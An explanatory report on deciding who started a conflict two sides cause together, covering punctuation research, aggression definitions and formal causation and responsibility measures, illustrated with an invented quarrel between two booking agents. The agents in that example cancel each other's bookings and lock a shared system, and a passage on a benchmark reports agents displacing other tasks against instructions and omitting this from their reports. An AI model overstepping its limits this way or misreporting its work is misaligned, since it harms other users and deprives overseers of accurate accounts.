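# Who Started It? Assigning Blame for Conflicts That Two Sides Cause Together

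## What it means to ask who started a conflict

Assigning blame for a conflict means deciding which party's conduct counts as its cause when the choices of several parties produced it together. Courts must do this after a brawl, commissions of inquiry after a war, and arbitrators after a broken contract. Recently, programs that monitor AI agents have had to do it too. This report uses the word *checker* for any person, institution or program that must make this decision. The task is hard because most quarrels go back and forth. One side does something unwelcome but permitted, the other strikes, and the first strikes back harder. Each can then point to a true fact that seems to make the other the culprit.

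### A quarrel over a loading dock

In an invented case, two software agents, A and B, book delivery slots for two firms that share one loading dock. B's firm already holds several slots for the coming week, and A's firm holds none. The rules let an agent book any free slot but forbid it to cancel the other firm's bookings or shut that firm out of the booking system.

| Step | What happens | Do the rules allow it? | Cost |
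|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A books every free slot | Yes | None counted |
| 2 | B, left with nothing to book, cancels two of A's bookings | No | 20 to A |
| 3 | A cancels four of B's bookings in reply | No | 40 to B |
| 4 | B locks the booking system in reply, and the dock stands idle | No | 100 to each |

Before step 1, A estimated a 60% chance that B would cancel some of the bookings, but a 10% chance if the booking took only half the free slots. By the end, A's firm had lost 120 and B's firm had lost 140.

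Either agent could have kept the dock open at each of its turns. If A had booked nothing, B would have had nothing to cancel. If B had left the bookings alone, A would have had nothing to respond to. If A had accepted the loss of 20, B would have had no reason to lock the system, and if B had accepted the loss of 40, trucks would have gone on unloading. So each of the four acts can be called "the cause of the idle dock." If A had booked half the slots at step 1, rather than none, the dock would probably still have stayed open, though A's own forecast left a 10% chance of a cancellation.

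### Four questions in one

Someone who asks who started this conflict may be asking who acted first, who broke a rule first, whose act made a difference, or who deserves blame. A acted first, if the record begins with the bookings. B broke a rule first, at step 2. Both agents' acts made a difference at every step. These answers don't settle who deserves blame, because that also depends on what each agent foresaw, what else it could have done, and whether its reply was proportionate.

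In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) separate responsibility from blame. They set three conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome: the person must be able to plan and act intentionally, the person's actions must be causally linked to the outcome, and the person must have been able to act otherwise. They avoid the word "blameworthiness" because their analysis leaves out intent, values and norms.

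The inquiry into the August 2008 war between Georgia and Russia shows why the separation matters. That December, the Council of the European Union set up a fact-finding mission, the first the Union had created after a ceasefire, according to the mission's report, IIFFMCG (2009). The mission found that Georgia's artillery barrage against the breakaway republic of South Ossetia started the war, but that Russia had provoked the conflict and then escalated the fighting beyond reasonable limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Georgia started it* (2009), the mission could not assign overall responsibility to one side alone. In a passage quoted in Civil.ge's *EU-Funded Report on August War*, the mission said that an explanation had to cover years of provocations, threats and violence as well as the first night's shelling. Both governments then announced that the report supported their version,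 as DW's *South Ossetia war* (2009) noted. Russia could cite the opening barrage, and Georgia could cite the provocation and the finding that Russia's response was illegal.

People with no stake in a conflict also confuse these questions, especially the second and third. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes a case in which a man named Mark is rollerblading on a footpath when a cat startles a pedestrian, who steps in front of him, and the two collide. When asked for the cause, participants overwhelmingly name the cat. When the case is the same except that a rule forbids rollerblading on the footpath, they overwhelmingly name Mark.

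That shift might be sensible, since obeying the rule would have prevented the collision. But in five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants, Güver and Kneer found that people also rate rule-breakers as more causal when the rule has no bearing on the harm, or no point at all. Their examples are a duty to wear a helmet, which does not protect the pedestrian, and a ban on skating in a grey shirt. They attribute the effect to bias, arguing that people want to blame the rule-breaker and so exaggerate that person's causal role. A rival explanation is that people interpret "who caused it?" as "who is accountable?". Under either explanation, a checker cannot rely on everyday statements about causes to identify what made a difference. Observers of the dock would probably overlook step 1, the only one of the four acts that the rules allow, even though the outcome also depended on it.

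### Provocation, initiation, retaliation, escalation

A *provocation* is an act that is not itself an attack but makes an attack by the other side more likely. Step 1 was a provocation because, by A's forecast, the full booking carried a 60% risk of a cancellation. An act that angers the other side without making an attack more likely does not count. For example, a firm that wins customers from a rival may enrage the rival without making sabotage more likely. The definition still covers a lot of innocent conduct, so calling an act a provocation does not yet condemn it. Booking half the slots, for instance, would have been a provocation because it would have carried a 10% risk of a cancellation, while booking none carried no risk.

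*Initiation* is the first act in a sequence to break the rule against attacking or harming the other side. In the dock example, this is B's cancellation at step 2. *Retaliation* is a harmful response to an earlier act by the other side. Steps 3 and 4 are retaliation, and so is step 2, because B was responding to A's bookings. A's firm will call step 2 the start of the quarrel and B's firm will call it a reply, and both descriptions are accurate.

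In both law and ordinary speech, "starting" a fight can mean either provoking it or being the first to attack. The legal scholar Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, argues that people who knowingly and without justification provoke an attack lose the right to defend themselves against it because "they start the fight". Yet the person who attacks them still acts wrongly, whereas an initial aggressor's actions make a forceful defence permissible. A checker who knows only that someone "started it" therefore cannot tell whether the other side was entitled to hit back.

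An *escalation* is a step that causes more harm than the step it responds to. Step 3 responds to a loss of 20 with a loss of 40, and step 4 responds to that with a loss of 100 to each firm, including B's own. Writers on strategy define the word differently. A study from Ifri, a French institute of international relations, defines it partly by motive, as belligerents increasing the force or breadth of their attacks to gain advantage or avoid defeat. HCSS's *Back to the Brink*, a Dutch study of international crises, defines it by perception, so a dispute escalates when at least one other party considers that a change in a state's behaviour has crossed a threshold.

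On the perception-based definition, two parties can disagree about whether any escalation took place. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) gives the example of Taiwan. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, most Americans saw the visit as consistent with the status quo, while China saw a significant escalation. When China's defence minister declared that his country would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, Americans saw an escalation and China saw the status quo. Comparing levels of harm avoids this problem at the dock, where every step has a price, but it does not help much where the parties disagree about what counts as harm.

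### Games, strategies and but-for causes

To judge whether an act made a difference, a checker needs a model of the other ways events could have gone. The standard model in game theory is the *game played in turns*, which Baier and colleagues represent as a branching tree. Each fork belongs to one player or to chance, and its branches are the actions available at that point. A mark at each endpoint shows whether the outcome in question, here the idle dock, occurred. A *play* is a path from the root of the tree to an endpoint. Steps 1 to 4 make up one play, and the booking log contains only that play.

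A *strategy* is a full plan of what a party would do in every situation it might face, including situations that never arose. It can involve chance, so B's strategy might include cancelling with probability 0.6 after a full booking and 0.1 after a half booking, as A forecast. That forecast cannot be checked from the log alone, because different strategies can produce the same log. Suppose one version of B cancels only when A takes every free slot, and another cancels whenever A books anything. Both cancel after a full booking, so their logs are identical. But A's choice to take every slot instead of half made a difference only with the first B, since the second would have cancelled either way. To tell them apart, a checker needs evidence from outside the log, such as B's instructions or its behaviour in other weeks.

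A *but-for cause* is an act without which the outcome would not have happened, given how everything else would have responded to the act's absence. Whether an act was a but-for cause is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The test is attractive because it isolates something people care about when they assign responsibility, which is whether the act changed the outcome.

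The usual way to apply the test is to hold the past fixed until just before the act, remove the act and let events continue. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1973 theory of causation on this reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains in detail. To test step 3, a checker keeps A's bookings and B's two cancellations in place and uses B's strategy to work out what B would have done if A had not replied.

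All four steps at the dock pass the but-for test, and so does the decision, years earlier, to build one dock instead of two. When several acts are each necessary for a single harm, the law commonly holds each actor fully liable. It also requires "proximate" cause, which limits the but-for causes that count to those close enough to the harm. Formal causal tests also go further than the but-for question, but they too leave blame as a separate question.

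### Why "do not start conflicts" needs a checker

Whether an act breaks the rule "do not start conflicts" depends on what the other side had already done and on what "start" means. If it means being the first to break a rule, A can book every slot, expecting a cancellation, without starting the conflict. If it means doing anything that makes an attack more likely, A may not book even half the slots. A one-sentence rule is unlikely to avoid both results, so somebody has to judge individual cases.

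The parties to a conflict are badly placed to establish who started it. Georgia's government maintained that it opened its operation at 11:35 p.m. on 7 August 2008 to counter a Russian invasion already under way. DW reported that the European mission found no evidence that Russian troops had moved in before Georgia's attack. Even if both governments had endorsed a rule against starting wars, someone else would have had to examine the facts before anyone could tell which of them had broken it.

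AI developers already write rules that depend on how the other side behaves. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its model Claude should be courteous to AI agents it does not work for, as long as they maintain basic courtesy too. Claude may treat such an agent with suspicion once it is clear that the agent is adversarial or acting with ill intent. Two agents under this rule could each conclude that the other stopped being courteous first, and each would still be following the rule as it understood events.

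Agents also break plain instructions. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 cases in which an agent's task needed something another task was already using, such as disk space, a file lock or a meeting room. One run closely resembles step 2 at the dock. An agent told to book an eight-seat room found the only suitable one taken by a recurring team meeting, cancelled that meeting, and reported only that it had booked the client meeting and sent the invitations. Across all runs, agents completed their own task and made the existing one fail 44.5% of the time, and still did so 38.2% of the time when told to avoid affecting existing work. The benchmark is a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in real offices, and the rate was lower, at 26.9%, in its everyday cases (rooms, calendars, reservations). When an agent had deliberately displaced the other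 task and succeeded, its final answer mentioned neither the conflict nor the intervention in 31.9% of cases, so a checker that relied on the agents' own accounts would miss those cases.

The displaced tasks in *ClashBench* take no action in response. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that when agents do trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers and is hard to attribute clearly. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers two colliding vehicles and adds that a fair division of responsibility may depend on what each party was able to do.

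A checker called to the dock has several decisions to make, and their order matters because the later ones mostly depend on the earlier ones.

1. Where does the record begin, and what standard of conduct is the baseline for each step? If B had taken nearly every slot the week before, step 1 might look like a reply.
2. Which choices made a difference to the idle dock, and how should the checker divide the loss among them?
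3. Does A answer for B's cancellation, having forecast a 60% chance of it?
4. Was each reply justified, and was it in proportion? A cancelled four bookings for two, and B answered by closing the whole dock.
5. Does either agent carry a bad name into next week's bookings?
6. What if the two agents' logs disagree, and B's shows a hostile act by A that A's does not contain?
7. Could the dock's owner write each side's duties down in advance, so that less remains to judge afterwards?
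8. How often does the checker itself get it wrong, and would its verdict stay the same if A and B swapped names?

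## Choosing where the sequence begins

Before judging any step, a checker has to choose where the record starts and what baseline to use. An act before the starting point cannot count as a provocation or a breach. The *baseline* is the state of affairs or standard of permitted conduct against which a step counts as a breach. At the loading dock, the booking rules are one possible baseline, and an even split of the slots is another. The parties usually make both choices themselves long before they call in a checker, and they tend to choose differently.

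### How two people divide one exchange

*Pragmatics of human communication* (Watzlawick, Beavin and Jackson, 1967) gives the best-known account of this disagreement. It uses the word *punctuation* for the way people group a continuous exchange into causes and effects, much as full stops group words into sentences. Its main example, which Krimpedia's *Discrepant punctuation* reproduces, is a husband who withdraws and a wife who nags. Suppose their acts are numbered in order, with his odd and hers even. The husband groups them as 2-3-4, 4-5-6 and so on, so every group opens with her nagging and his withdrawal is only a response. The wife groups them as 1-2-3, 3-4-5 and so on, so every group opens with his withdrawal. They agree on what happened and in what order, but disagree about who is reacting to whom.

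Watzlawick and colleagues find the same pattern in arms races. They quote the philosopher C. E. M. Joad, who described in 1939 how one nation arms to protect itself, its neighbours see a threat and arm in turn, and the first nation then cites their weapons as a reason to acquire more.

Bernal (1978), in *Couple Interactions*, repeats a mathematical analogy from the same book. The endless series S = a − a + a − a + … seems to have a different total depending on where the brackets go:

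- (a − a) + (a − a) + … = 0
- a − (a − a) − (a − a) − … = a
- a − (a − a + a − …) = a − S, which would make S equal to a/2

The running total of this series alternates between a and 0 forever, so it has no ordinary sum, and any answer depends on where the brackets go. A finite series has the same sum wherever they go. The analogy is therefore better suited to a feud so old that nobody knows how it began than to the dock log, which has four entries and a definite first one.

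The married couple also differ from the two booking agents because withdrawing and nagging, however unpleasant, are both permitted. The husband's case therefore differs from the wife's only in how each groups the events. At the dock, step 2 broke a rule and step 1 did not, however the steps are grouped. Punctuation explains why A and B each feel provoked, but it does not show that they are equally at fault.

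Bernal tested whether conflicting punctuation is associated with unhappy relationships. He visited 20 couples at home for about three hours each. Ten were seeking treatment. The other ten were not, and he matched them to the first ten on age, income, education and length of relationship. Each couple acted out a discussion of their most important disagreement and another of their least important one. The partners then ranked four possible causes of each partner's behaviour: the issue, the person, the interaction between them and the situation. They also said whether they were fully, partly or not at all responsible for their own behaviour.

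Distressed partners tended to hold each other responsible, while non-distressed partners more often shared responsibility. But some couples punctuated their exchanges completely differently and accepted this as part of the relationship. In other couples, one partner tried to impose their version on the other. Bernal concluded that acknowledging such differences may matter more than resolving them. Twenty couples are too few to settle the point, and a checker usually has to give a verdict whether or not the parties acknowledge their differences.

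### Why accounts tend to begin with the other side

People group events in this way even when they have no case to argue. *He Who Cast the First Stone Probably Didn’t* (Gilbert, 2006) describes an experiment by the psychologist William Swann and colleagues in which pairs of volunteers played world leaders deciding whether to start a nuclear war. The players took turns making statements. Afterwards the researchers showed them some of the statements and asked what had come just before and just after each one. When volunteers saw their own statement, they remembered what had led them to make it, and when they saw their partner's, they remembered how they had replied. In both cases they recalled a statement by their partner followed by one of their own. They recalled less easily how their own words had prompted their partner's.

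The direction of the grouping depends on how people see their own role. Swann, Pelham and Roberts (1987) put some participants in a simulated arms race in an offensive frame of mind and others in a defensive one. Those on the offensive saw their own acts as causing their partner's, while those on the defensive saw their partner's acts as causing their own. The defensive grouping also hid people's influence on their partners, which encouraged them to attribute the partner's behaviour to character. A checker will probably meet the defensive version more often. Gilbert remarks that it is hard to think of any partisan in the Middle East since 1948 who has claimed to be doing anything but responding to the other side.

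Parties also disagree about when a conflict began and whether it is over. In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) asked people for two true stories each, one about a time somebody angered them and one about a time they angered somebody else. As victims, people tended to describe the offence as arbitrary or incomprehensible, and as part of a long history with continuing harm. As perpetrators, they tended to give understandable reasons for what they did and to describe an isolated incident that was now over. The same people wrote both kinds of story, so differences between the people who wrote them cannot explain the contrast.

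Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some conflicts arise from this difference. A victim stifles anger through several provocations and finally responds to all of them at once. The perpetrator, who noticed only the last provocation, sees an overreaction. The victim will want the record to go back further than the perpetrator does, and each will sincerely believe the other's version is distorted.

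The two stories in the 1990 study concerned different events, so people may have chosen graver incidents when asked about being a victim. *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* (1997) avoided this problem in three experiments by giving everyone the same story. Participants read it while identifying with the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. Both groups distorted it to about the same extent, and more than a comparison group did. This held even in the experiment where some participants were told to be as accurate as they could. A checker who routinely adopts the victim's starting point therefore can't assume that the record will be more accurate.

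Later studies found similar gaps in other settings, though not always large ones. *I and My Friends are Good People* had a little over 200 people imagine either committing a rude act or suffering one. Those who imagined committing the act gave it an average rating of 4.52, and those who imagined suffering it gave it 3.74, where a higher number is more favourable. The difference was modest, at 0.39 standard deviations. Those who imagined committing the act were also more likely to think its cause was temporary. They blamed the situation somewhat more, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

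*Being hurt and hurting others* (Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin, 2005) compares one victim story and one perpetrator story from each of 112 children and teenagers, from preschool to tenth grade. The two kinds of story differed in content and coherence but were equally long and detailed, so the amount of detail in an account is a poor guide to whether the teller was the victim or the perpetrator.

Two student theses, *Harming Others and Being Harmed*, which drew on 198 undergraduates, and *Adult Narratives of Conflict in Romantic Relationships*, found that people's accounts concentrate on what the perpetrator did and how the victim felt. A checker who collects an account from each side may therefore learn a lot about the disputed act but little about what the victim did beforehand, which the checker needs to know when deciding whether to extend the record.

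It is less clear that people forget their own wrongs. In *Asymmetric memory for harming versus being harmed*, Helion, Helzer and colleagues (2020) found that people recalled more occasions when somebody had wronged them than when they had wronged somebody. The gap disappeared for unintentional wrongs. In *Do We Really Forget Our Moral Transgressions*, Messina, Buzzo and Berntsen (2026) ran five studies with a new memory task and found no evidence that people selectively forget their moral failings. Both results could be true, since people may remember their own wrongs well and still remember other people's more easily. Either way, a party that starts its list of grievances with the other side's act is not necessarily hiding anything.

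The two sides may also disagree less about what was done than about whether it was appropriate. Across the four experimental designs in *Actor or victim of aggression*, people who performed an act judged it more appropriate than people on the receiving end of the same act did, but the two groups' ratings of how aggressive it was did not differ significantly. If that pattern is general, a more detailed log will not reconcile the parties, because they describe the act in much the same way but judge it against different baselines.

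### How observers apportion blame

Outsiders can be biased about where a conflict started. In a 1976 experiment that Bernal summarises, he and a colleague played people a recording of a couple in which one spouse appealed and the other withdrew. Listeners who identified with one spouse put more responsibility on the other. They showed the same bias when asked to pick out the statements that had made matters worse.

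Observers who favour neither side may still think less of a victim for retaliating. *Perception of an Aggressor and His Victim* (1979) reports two experiments in which a total of 320 college students read about a simple act of aggression. They rated the victim less positively on every dimension when the victim retaliated, even though they knew who had attacked first. The experiments compared victims who retaliated with victims who did not, so they do not show that people blame the retaliator more than the original aggressor. But a victim who persuades whoever is judging the conflict to start the sequence earlier may gain less sympathy than expected.

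### Rules that fix the start

Institutions often avoid these arguments by choosing the starting point in advance. In conventions signed in London in July 1933, the Soviet Union and several other states agreed that the aggressor in a conflict would be the first state to commit one of five acts, including invasion, naval blockade and support for armed bands. An annex listed grievances that could not excuse such an act, among them economic boycotts and unpaid debts. Anyone applying the conventions therefore mainly had to establish which state had committed one of the five acts first.

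UN General Assembly Resolution 3314, which defined aggression in December 1974, has a weaker version of the rule. Article 2 makes the first use of armed force in violation of the UN Charter "prima facie evidence" of aggression, meaning evidence that is enough unless something outweighs it. The Security Council can still decide that other relevant circumstances make a finding of aggression unjustified, for example that the acts or their consequences were not grave enough.

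The presumption applies only to force that contravenes the Charter, and Article 6 leaves the Charter's provisions on lawful force, including self-defence, unchanged. The checker therefore has to decide whether the first use of force was lawful before applying the presumption. Article 5 adds that no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify aggression, so an old grievance can count for little except as one of the Council's "relevant circumstances". If the Council overturns the presumption, the state that used force first is not labelled the aggressor, but that decision does not make its opponent the aggressor.

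Even with such a rule, parties can argue about which act comes first. In May 1967 Egypt announced that it was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and on 5 June Israel bombed Egypt's airfields. Israel acted first if the record starts with the bombing, but it maintained that the closure was already an act of war. Article 3 of Resolution 3314, written seven years later, lists the blockade of a state's ports or coasts as an act of aggression. A checker who applied that article and considered the closure a blockade would start the record with Egypt's closure, about two weeks before the bombing.

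The advantage of a first-use rule is that observers who disagree about decades of history can often agree about who fired first. The rule also gives each side a reason to hold its fire. Its drawback is that a government can do a lot of damage without using force, for example through boycotts or threats, and still appear to be the victim when its opponent finally strikes. Perhaps for this reason, members of the International Criminal Court left the first-use presumption out of their 2010 definition of the crime of aggression, although they adopted the list of acts. They ask whether an act's character, gravity and scale make it a manifest violation of the UN Charter.

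Researchers who compile conflict data face the same problem on a much larger scale. The Militarized Interstate Disputes data, part of the Correlates of War project, cover cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. For each dispute, coders record which side took the first militarized action. They separately record whether each state wanted to change the status quo before the dispute, for example by gaining territory or changing the other state's policy. A state that mobilizes troops first to keep what it already holds can therefore be recorded as the initiator even if it didn't want change. Both states can also be recorded as wanting change, for example when each claims land that the other controls.

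Coders record the two entries separately, so they don't have to combine them into a verdict on fault. The method still needs an arbitrary boundary between disputes. A dispute ends when six months pass without a militarized act, and the next such act opens a new one. Suppose one state seizes a border post in January and the other shells it in September. The shelling counts as the first act of a new dispute, though in May it would have counted as a response within the old one. Coders can apply the six-month limit consistently, but it can turn a slow retaliator into an initiator. The status quo entry has a similar drawback, because a state that took land by force long ago counts as defending the status quo.

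### The dock from three starting points

To see how much these choices matter, suppose the dock has twelve slots a week. B's firm already holds six for the coming week, and A books the other six at step 1. A also has an earlier grievance, step 0. The week before, all twelve slots were free and B booked ten. The rules allowed this, but A's firm had to pay 30 to store goods that its trucks could not deliver. A says it took every free slot this week to avoid running short again.

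The table shows who commits the first breach in the record under three baselines. The first is the written booking rules alone. The other two add an unwritten duty to share, which could mean either taking no more than half of the free slots or holding no more than half of the week's slots.

| Record begins | Written rules only | At most half the free slots | At most half the week's slots | Losses in the record |
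|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0: B books ten of twelve | B, at step 2 | B, at step 0 | B, at step 0 | A 150, B 140 |
| Step 1: A books the last six | B, at step 2 | A, at step 1 | B, at step 2 | A 120, B 140 |
| Step 2: B cancels two | B, at step 2 | B, at step 2 | B, at step 2 | A 120, B 140 |

If the record starts at step 2, B appears to have attacked without provocation. If it starts at step 1, it includes A's full booking and the forecast that came with it, so B's cancellation looks like a response to provocation. If it starts at step 0, the full booking looks like a response too, and A becomes the firm that has lost more. B could then point to an earlier week when A had taken most of the slots, and A could look for one before that.

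Under the written rules, however, B commits the first breach from all three starting points, though the starting point does affect how much sympathy B deserves. A is first in only one of the nine combinations, where the record starts at step 1 and the duty to share covers only the free slots. To call A the first to do wrong, B's firm has to defend both of those choices.

A first-use presumption like the one in Resolution 3314 would also count against B. B could argue in rebuttal that cancelling two bookings, at a cost of 20, was too minor to matter. If accepted, that argument would clear B of starting the conflict but wouldn't show that A had started it. A coder using the dispute data's method would record that B took the first hostile action and that A wanted to change how the slots were distributed. If the coder also closed the file at the end of each week, step 0 would belong to a different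 dispute.

Even if step 0 doesn't count as a grievance, it can still be evidence about B's strategy, or about whether A's forecast was reasonable. Courts often make a similar distinction when they admit a defendant's past conduct to prove what the defendant knew, without trying the defendant for it again. A checker can therefore count breaches only from a later step and still read the earlier log.

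### When the parties dispute the baseline

Agreeing on a baseline can remove some of this trouble, as the written-rules column suggests. If a clear rule forbids cancelling the other firm's bookings, a reader can identify the first breach without examining last week's events, provided that the record goes back to step 2. This works because the rule existed before the quarrel, applied to both firms and covers the act in question.

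But A and B could both accept those rules and still disagree about whether other standards also applied. B's firm might say that no reasonable user of a shared dock takes every free slot. A's firm might agree that users should share, but reply that it did so because its six bookings brought the two firms level at six each. Both firms endorse equal shares, but B's applies the principle to the free slots and A's to the whole week, so a checker who names "fairness" as the baseline still has to choose between them.

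The quarrel over the Straits of Tiran was of this kind. Egypt argued that it was entitled to close the straits because they lay in its territorial waters and it was still in a state of war with Israel. Israel argued that they were an international waterway, open to its ships as to anyone else's. Both governments knew that Egypt had announced the closure. They disagreed about whether it was entitled to do so, and more evidence about the ships would not have settled that. Better observation can help in other disputes, where a party has failed to see an act or mistaken it for something else.

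Using the existing state of affairs as the baseline favours whoever got there first, so it does not avoid the problem. B's firm held six slots before A booked any. If that distribution sets the standard, every booking by A departs from it. A could reply that the distribution resulted from B's habit of booking early, but that would bring back the history the baseline was supposed to exclude.

A checker can still limit bias by choosing the starting rule before learning which party it helps and applying it to every case of the same kind. If the baseline is still disputed, the checker can give a conditional answer. At the dock, B was the first to break a written rule. A was the first to take more than its share this week only if each firm had a duty to leave half of the free slots for the other, and B's firm would have to show that this duty existed before A made its bookings.

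## Finding which choices made a difference, and dividing the blame

Given a starting point and a baseline, a checker can look for the choices that made a difference to the outcome. The but-for test is not very selective, since all four steps at the dock pass it, and it fails when two sides strike at once and either blow would have been enough.

Suppose instead that after step 3 both agents send a command to lock the booking system, the commands arrive together, and either one alone would have idled the dock. If either agent had held back, the other's command would still have locked the system. Neither command is a but-for cause, so a checker who used only the but-for test would have to conclude that neither command idled the dock.

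### Repairing the but-for test

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a solution that Richard Wright later developed in detail as the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and that is enough to produce the outcome, but would not be enough without the act. The set containing only A's lock command is enough to idle the dock, but removing the command leaves an empty set, which is not enough. The same reasoning applies to B's command, so both are causes.

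Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that nobody has defined "enough". In his example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David killed her, yet the poisoning and the drinking together look just as sufficient for her death as they would have been without him, which makes Claire's act a cause too. Wright answers that poison kills only someone who is still alive when it takes effect. Halpern replies that this condition adds nothing to sufficiency, because once Pamela has drunk the tea she ends up dead whether or not it holds. He also wonders where the list of conditions would end, since it might have to include that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

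Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl avoid the problem by starting from an explicit model. They describe a situation with variables, such as "A sends the command" and "the dock is idle", and write an equation for each variable that depends on others. To find out what would have happened, the checker sets one variable by hand and uses the remaining equations to calculate the others. In their 2001 and 2005 versions, an act can be a cause if the outcome depends on it after the checker changes some of the other variables, within limits. If the checker removes B's command, the state of the dock depends on A's, so A's command is a cause. B's command is a cause for the same reason.

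Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the definition. One or more acts are an *actual cause* of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The acts and the outcome both happened.
2. Some alternative to the acts would have avoided the outcome, while the checker holds a chosen set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they really had.
3. No smaller selection of the acts meets the first two conditions.

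The checker may now hold facts fixed but not change them. In the tie at the dock, B did send its command, so the outcome doesn't depend on A's command alone in any permitted test. The two commands together are the cause, and each is "part of" it. If the system had needed both commands to lock, each would have been a cause by itself. The older versions gave the same answer in both cases.

Freezing facts also handles cases where either of two acts would have been enough but one takes effect first. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If the checker freezes the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The checker can't freeze any fact that would make Billy's throw a cause. At the dock, if A's command had arrived a fraction of a second before B's, A alone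 would have caused the lock.

The two approaches are closer than this argument may make them seem. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives a definition modelled on NESS and conditions under which it agrees with the 2005 version. Those conditions hold in all the examples he and Pearl had considered. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, shows that a definition he and Joost Vennekens had proposed amounts to Wright's test plus a requirement that the act made a difference.

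Under either approach, the verdict depends on which alternatives the model includes. In Wright's example, one factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. If the first factory can discharge only 15 units or none, the second factory's discharge is not a cause, because 15 units cause the injury without it and 13 units alone are too few. But if the first factory could also have discharged 4 units, the second factory's discharge is a cause under the 2005 definition, because the injury would then have depended on its 13 units. A checker therefore has to decide what each party could have done before asking what made a difference.

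### From acts to strategies

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, restated the NESS test in terms of game theory. A group's choices are sufficient for an outcome if they guarantee it whatever everyone else does. One member's choice is a cause if the group's choices are sufficient with it but not without it. To measure how much each player contributed, Braham and van Hees favour a generalised form of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power. The ordinary index counts the winning groups that would lose if a given member left. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) describes their work as the most influential formal account to combine causation with what the agent knew, but disputes how they formulate the causal condition.

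When two sides act in turns, the causes found depend on whether the set contains acts or strategies. If a checker lists acts, B's lock is enough to idle the dock, so A's bookings are superfluous. If the checker lists strategies, B's might be "lock the system if A cancels my bookings". That strategy alone is not sufficient, because A might never cancel anything. Adding A's strategy of booking every slot and retaliating makes the set sufficient, so both strategies are causes.

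### Three kinds of responsibility

Baier and colleagues base their account on strategies. They define three kinds of responsibility, each of which belongs primarily to a group, which may have only one member. The group must be minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary members.

- *Forward responsibility* concerns the game before anyone has moved. A group has it if its members together have a plan that rules out the outcome, whatever the others do.
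- *Strategic responsibility* concerns what actually happened. A group has it if, at some point along the way, its members had both the power and the knowledge to guarantee that the outcome would not occur, whatever the others did.
- *Causal responsibility* also concerns what happened, but takes the others' strategies as given, along with any chance events. A group has it if another strategy of its own would have avoided the outcome against those strategies.

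The last two differ in a game where two players secretly choose heads or tails. Suppose one picks heads and the other tails. Each is causally responsible for the mismatch, because each could have prevented it by choosing the other side. But neither knew what the other would pick, so only the two together could have guaranteed a match, and only the two together are strategically responsible.

Baier and colleagues prove how forward, strategic and causal responsibility are related. A group is forward responsible exactly when, for every possible course of events that ends in the outcome, it contains a strategically responsible group, and no smaller group does. Every strategically responsible group contains a causally responsible one. They also show that if a checker translates a Halpern–Pearl model into a game, the causally responsible groups are exactly the but-for causes, including groups that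 are but-for causes only together. In the tie at the dock, neither agent is causally responsible alone, but the pair is, so the two still bear the blame together.

They disagree with Halpern about Suzy and Billy. His test depends on holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, and they object that nobody decided that the rock would miss. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, each unaware of the other. It may be physically possible to determine whose bullet arrives first, but morally and legally we would hold both responsible. For a checker, the choice probably depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know which command locked the system needs Halpern's answer, while an arbitrator judging the agents' conduct has little reason to care whose command arrived a fraction of a second earlier.

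### Shares for three guards

To divide responsibility among individuals, Baier and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. They consider every order in which the parties could join a group one at a time. In each order, the party whose arrival makes the group responsible gets the blame. A party's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the blame.

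Their example is a prisoner who dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Guard 2 does not know whether guard 1 loaded the gun, but guard 3 knows everything the others have done. Before anyone moves, guard 3 and either of the others could together guarantee the prisoner's survival, but no guard could do it alone. Guard 3 completes a responsible group in four of the six orders in which the guards can join. Guards 1 and 2 each do so in only one, when they join second, right after guard 3.

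Now suppose guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 shoots the prisoner.

| Kind of responsibility | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal, if guard 3 would have shot regardless | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal, if guard 1's loading of the gun incited guard 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows describe the same events. In the last row, guard 3 is of lower rank and wants to impress the others by finishing a job they had left undone, so he would not have fired if guard 1 had left the gun alone. Either of them could then have saved the prisoner, guard 1 by not loading the gun or guard 3 by not shooting. Each is causally responsible on his own, and they split the blame equally.

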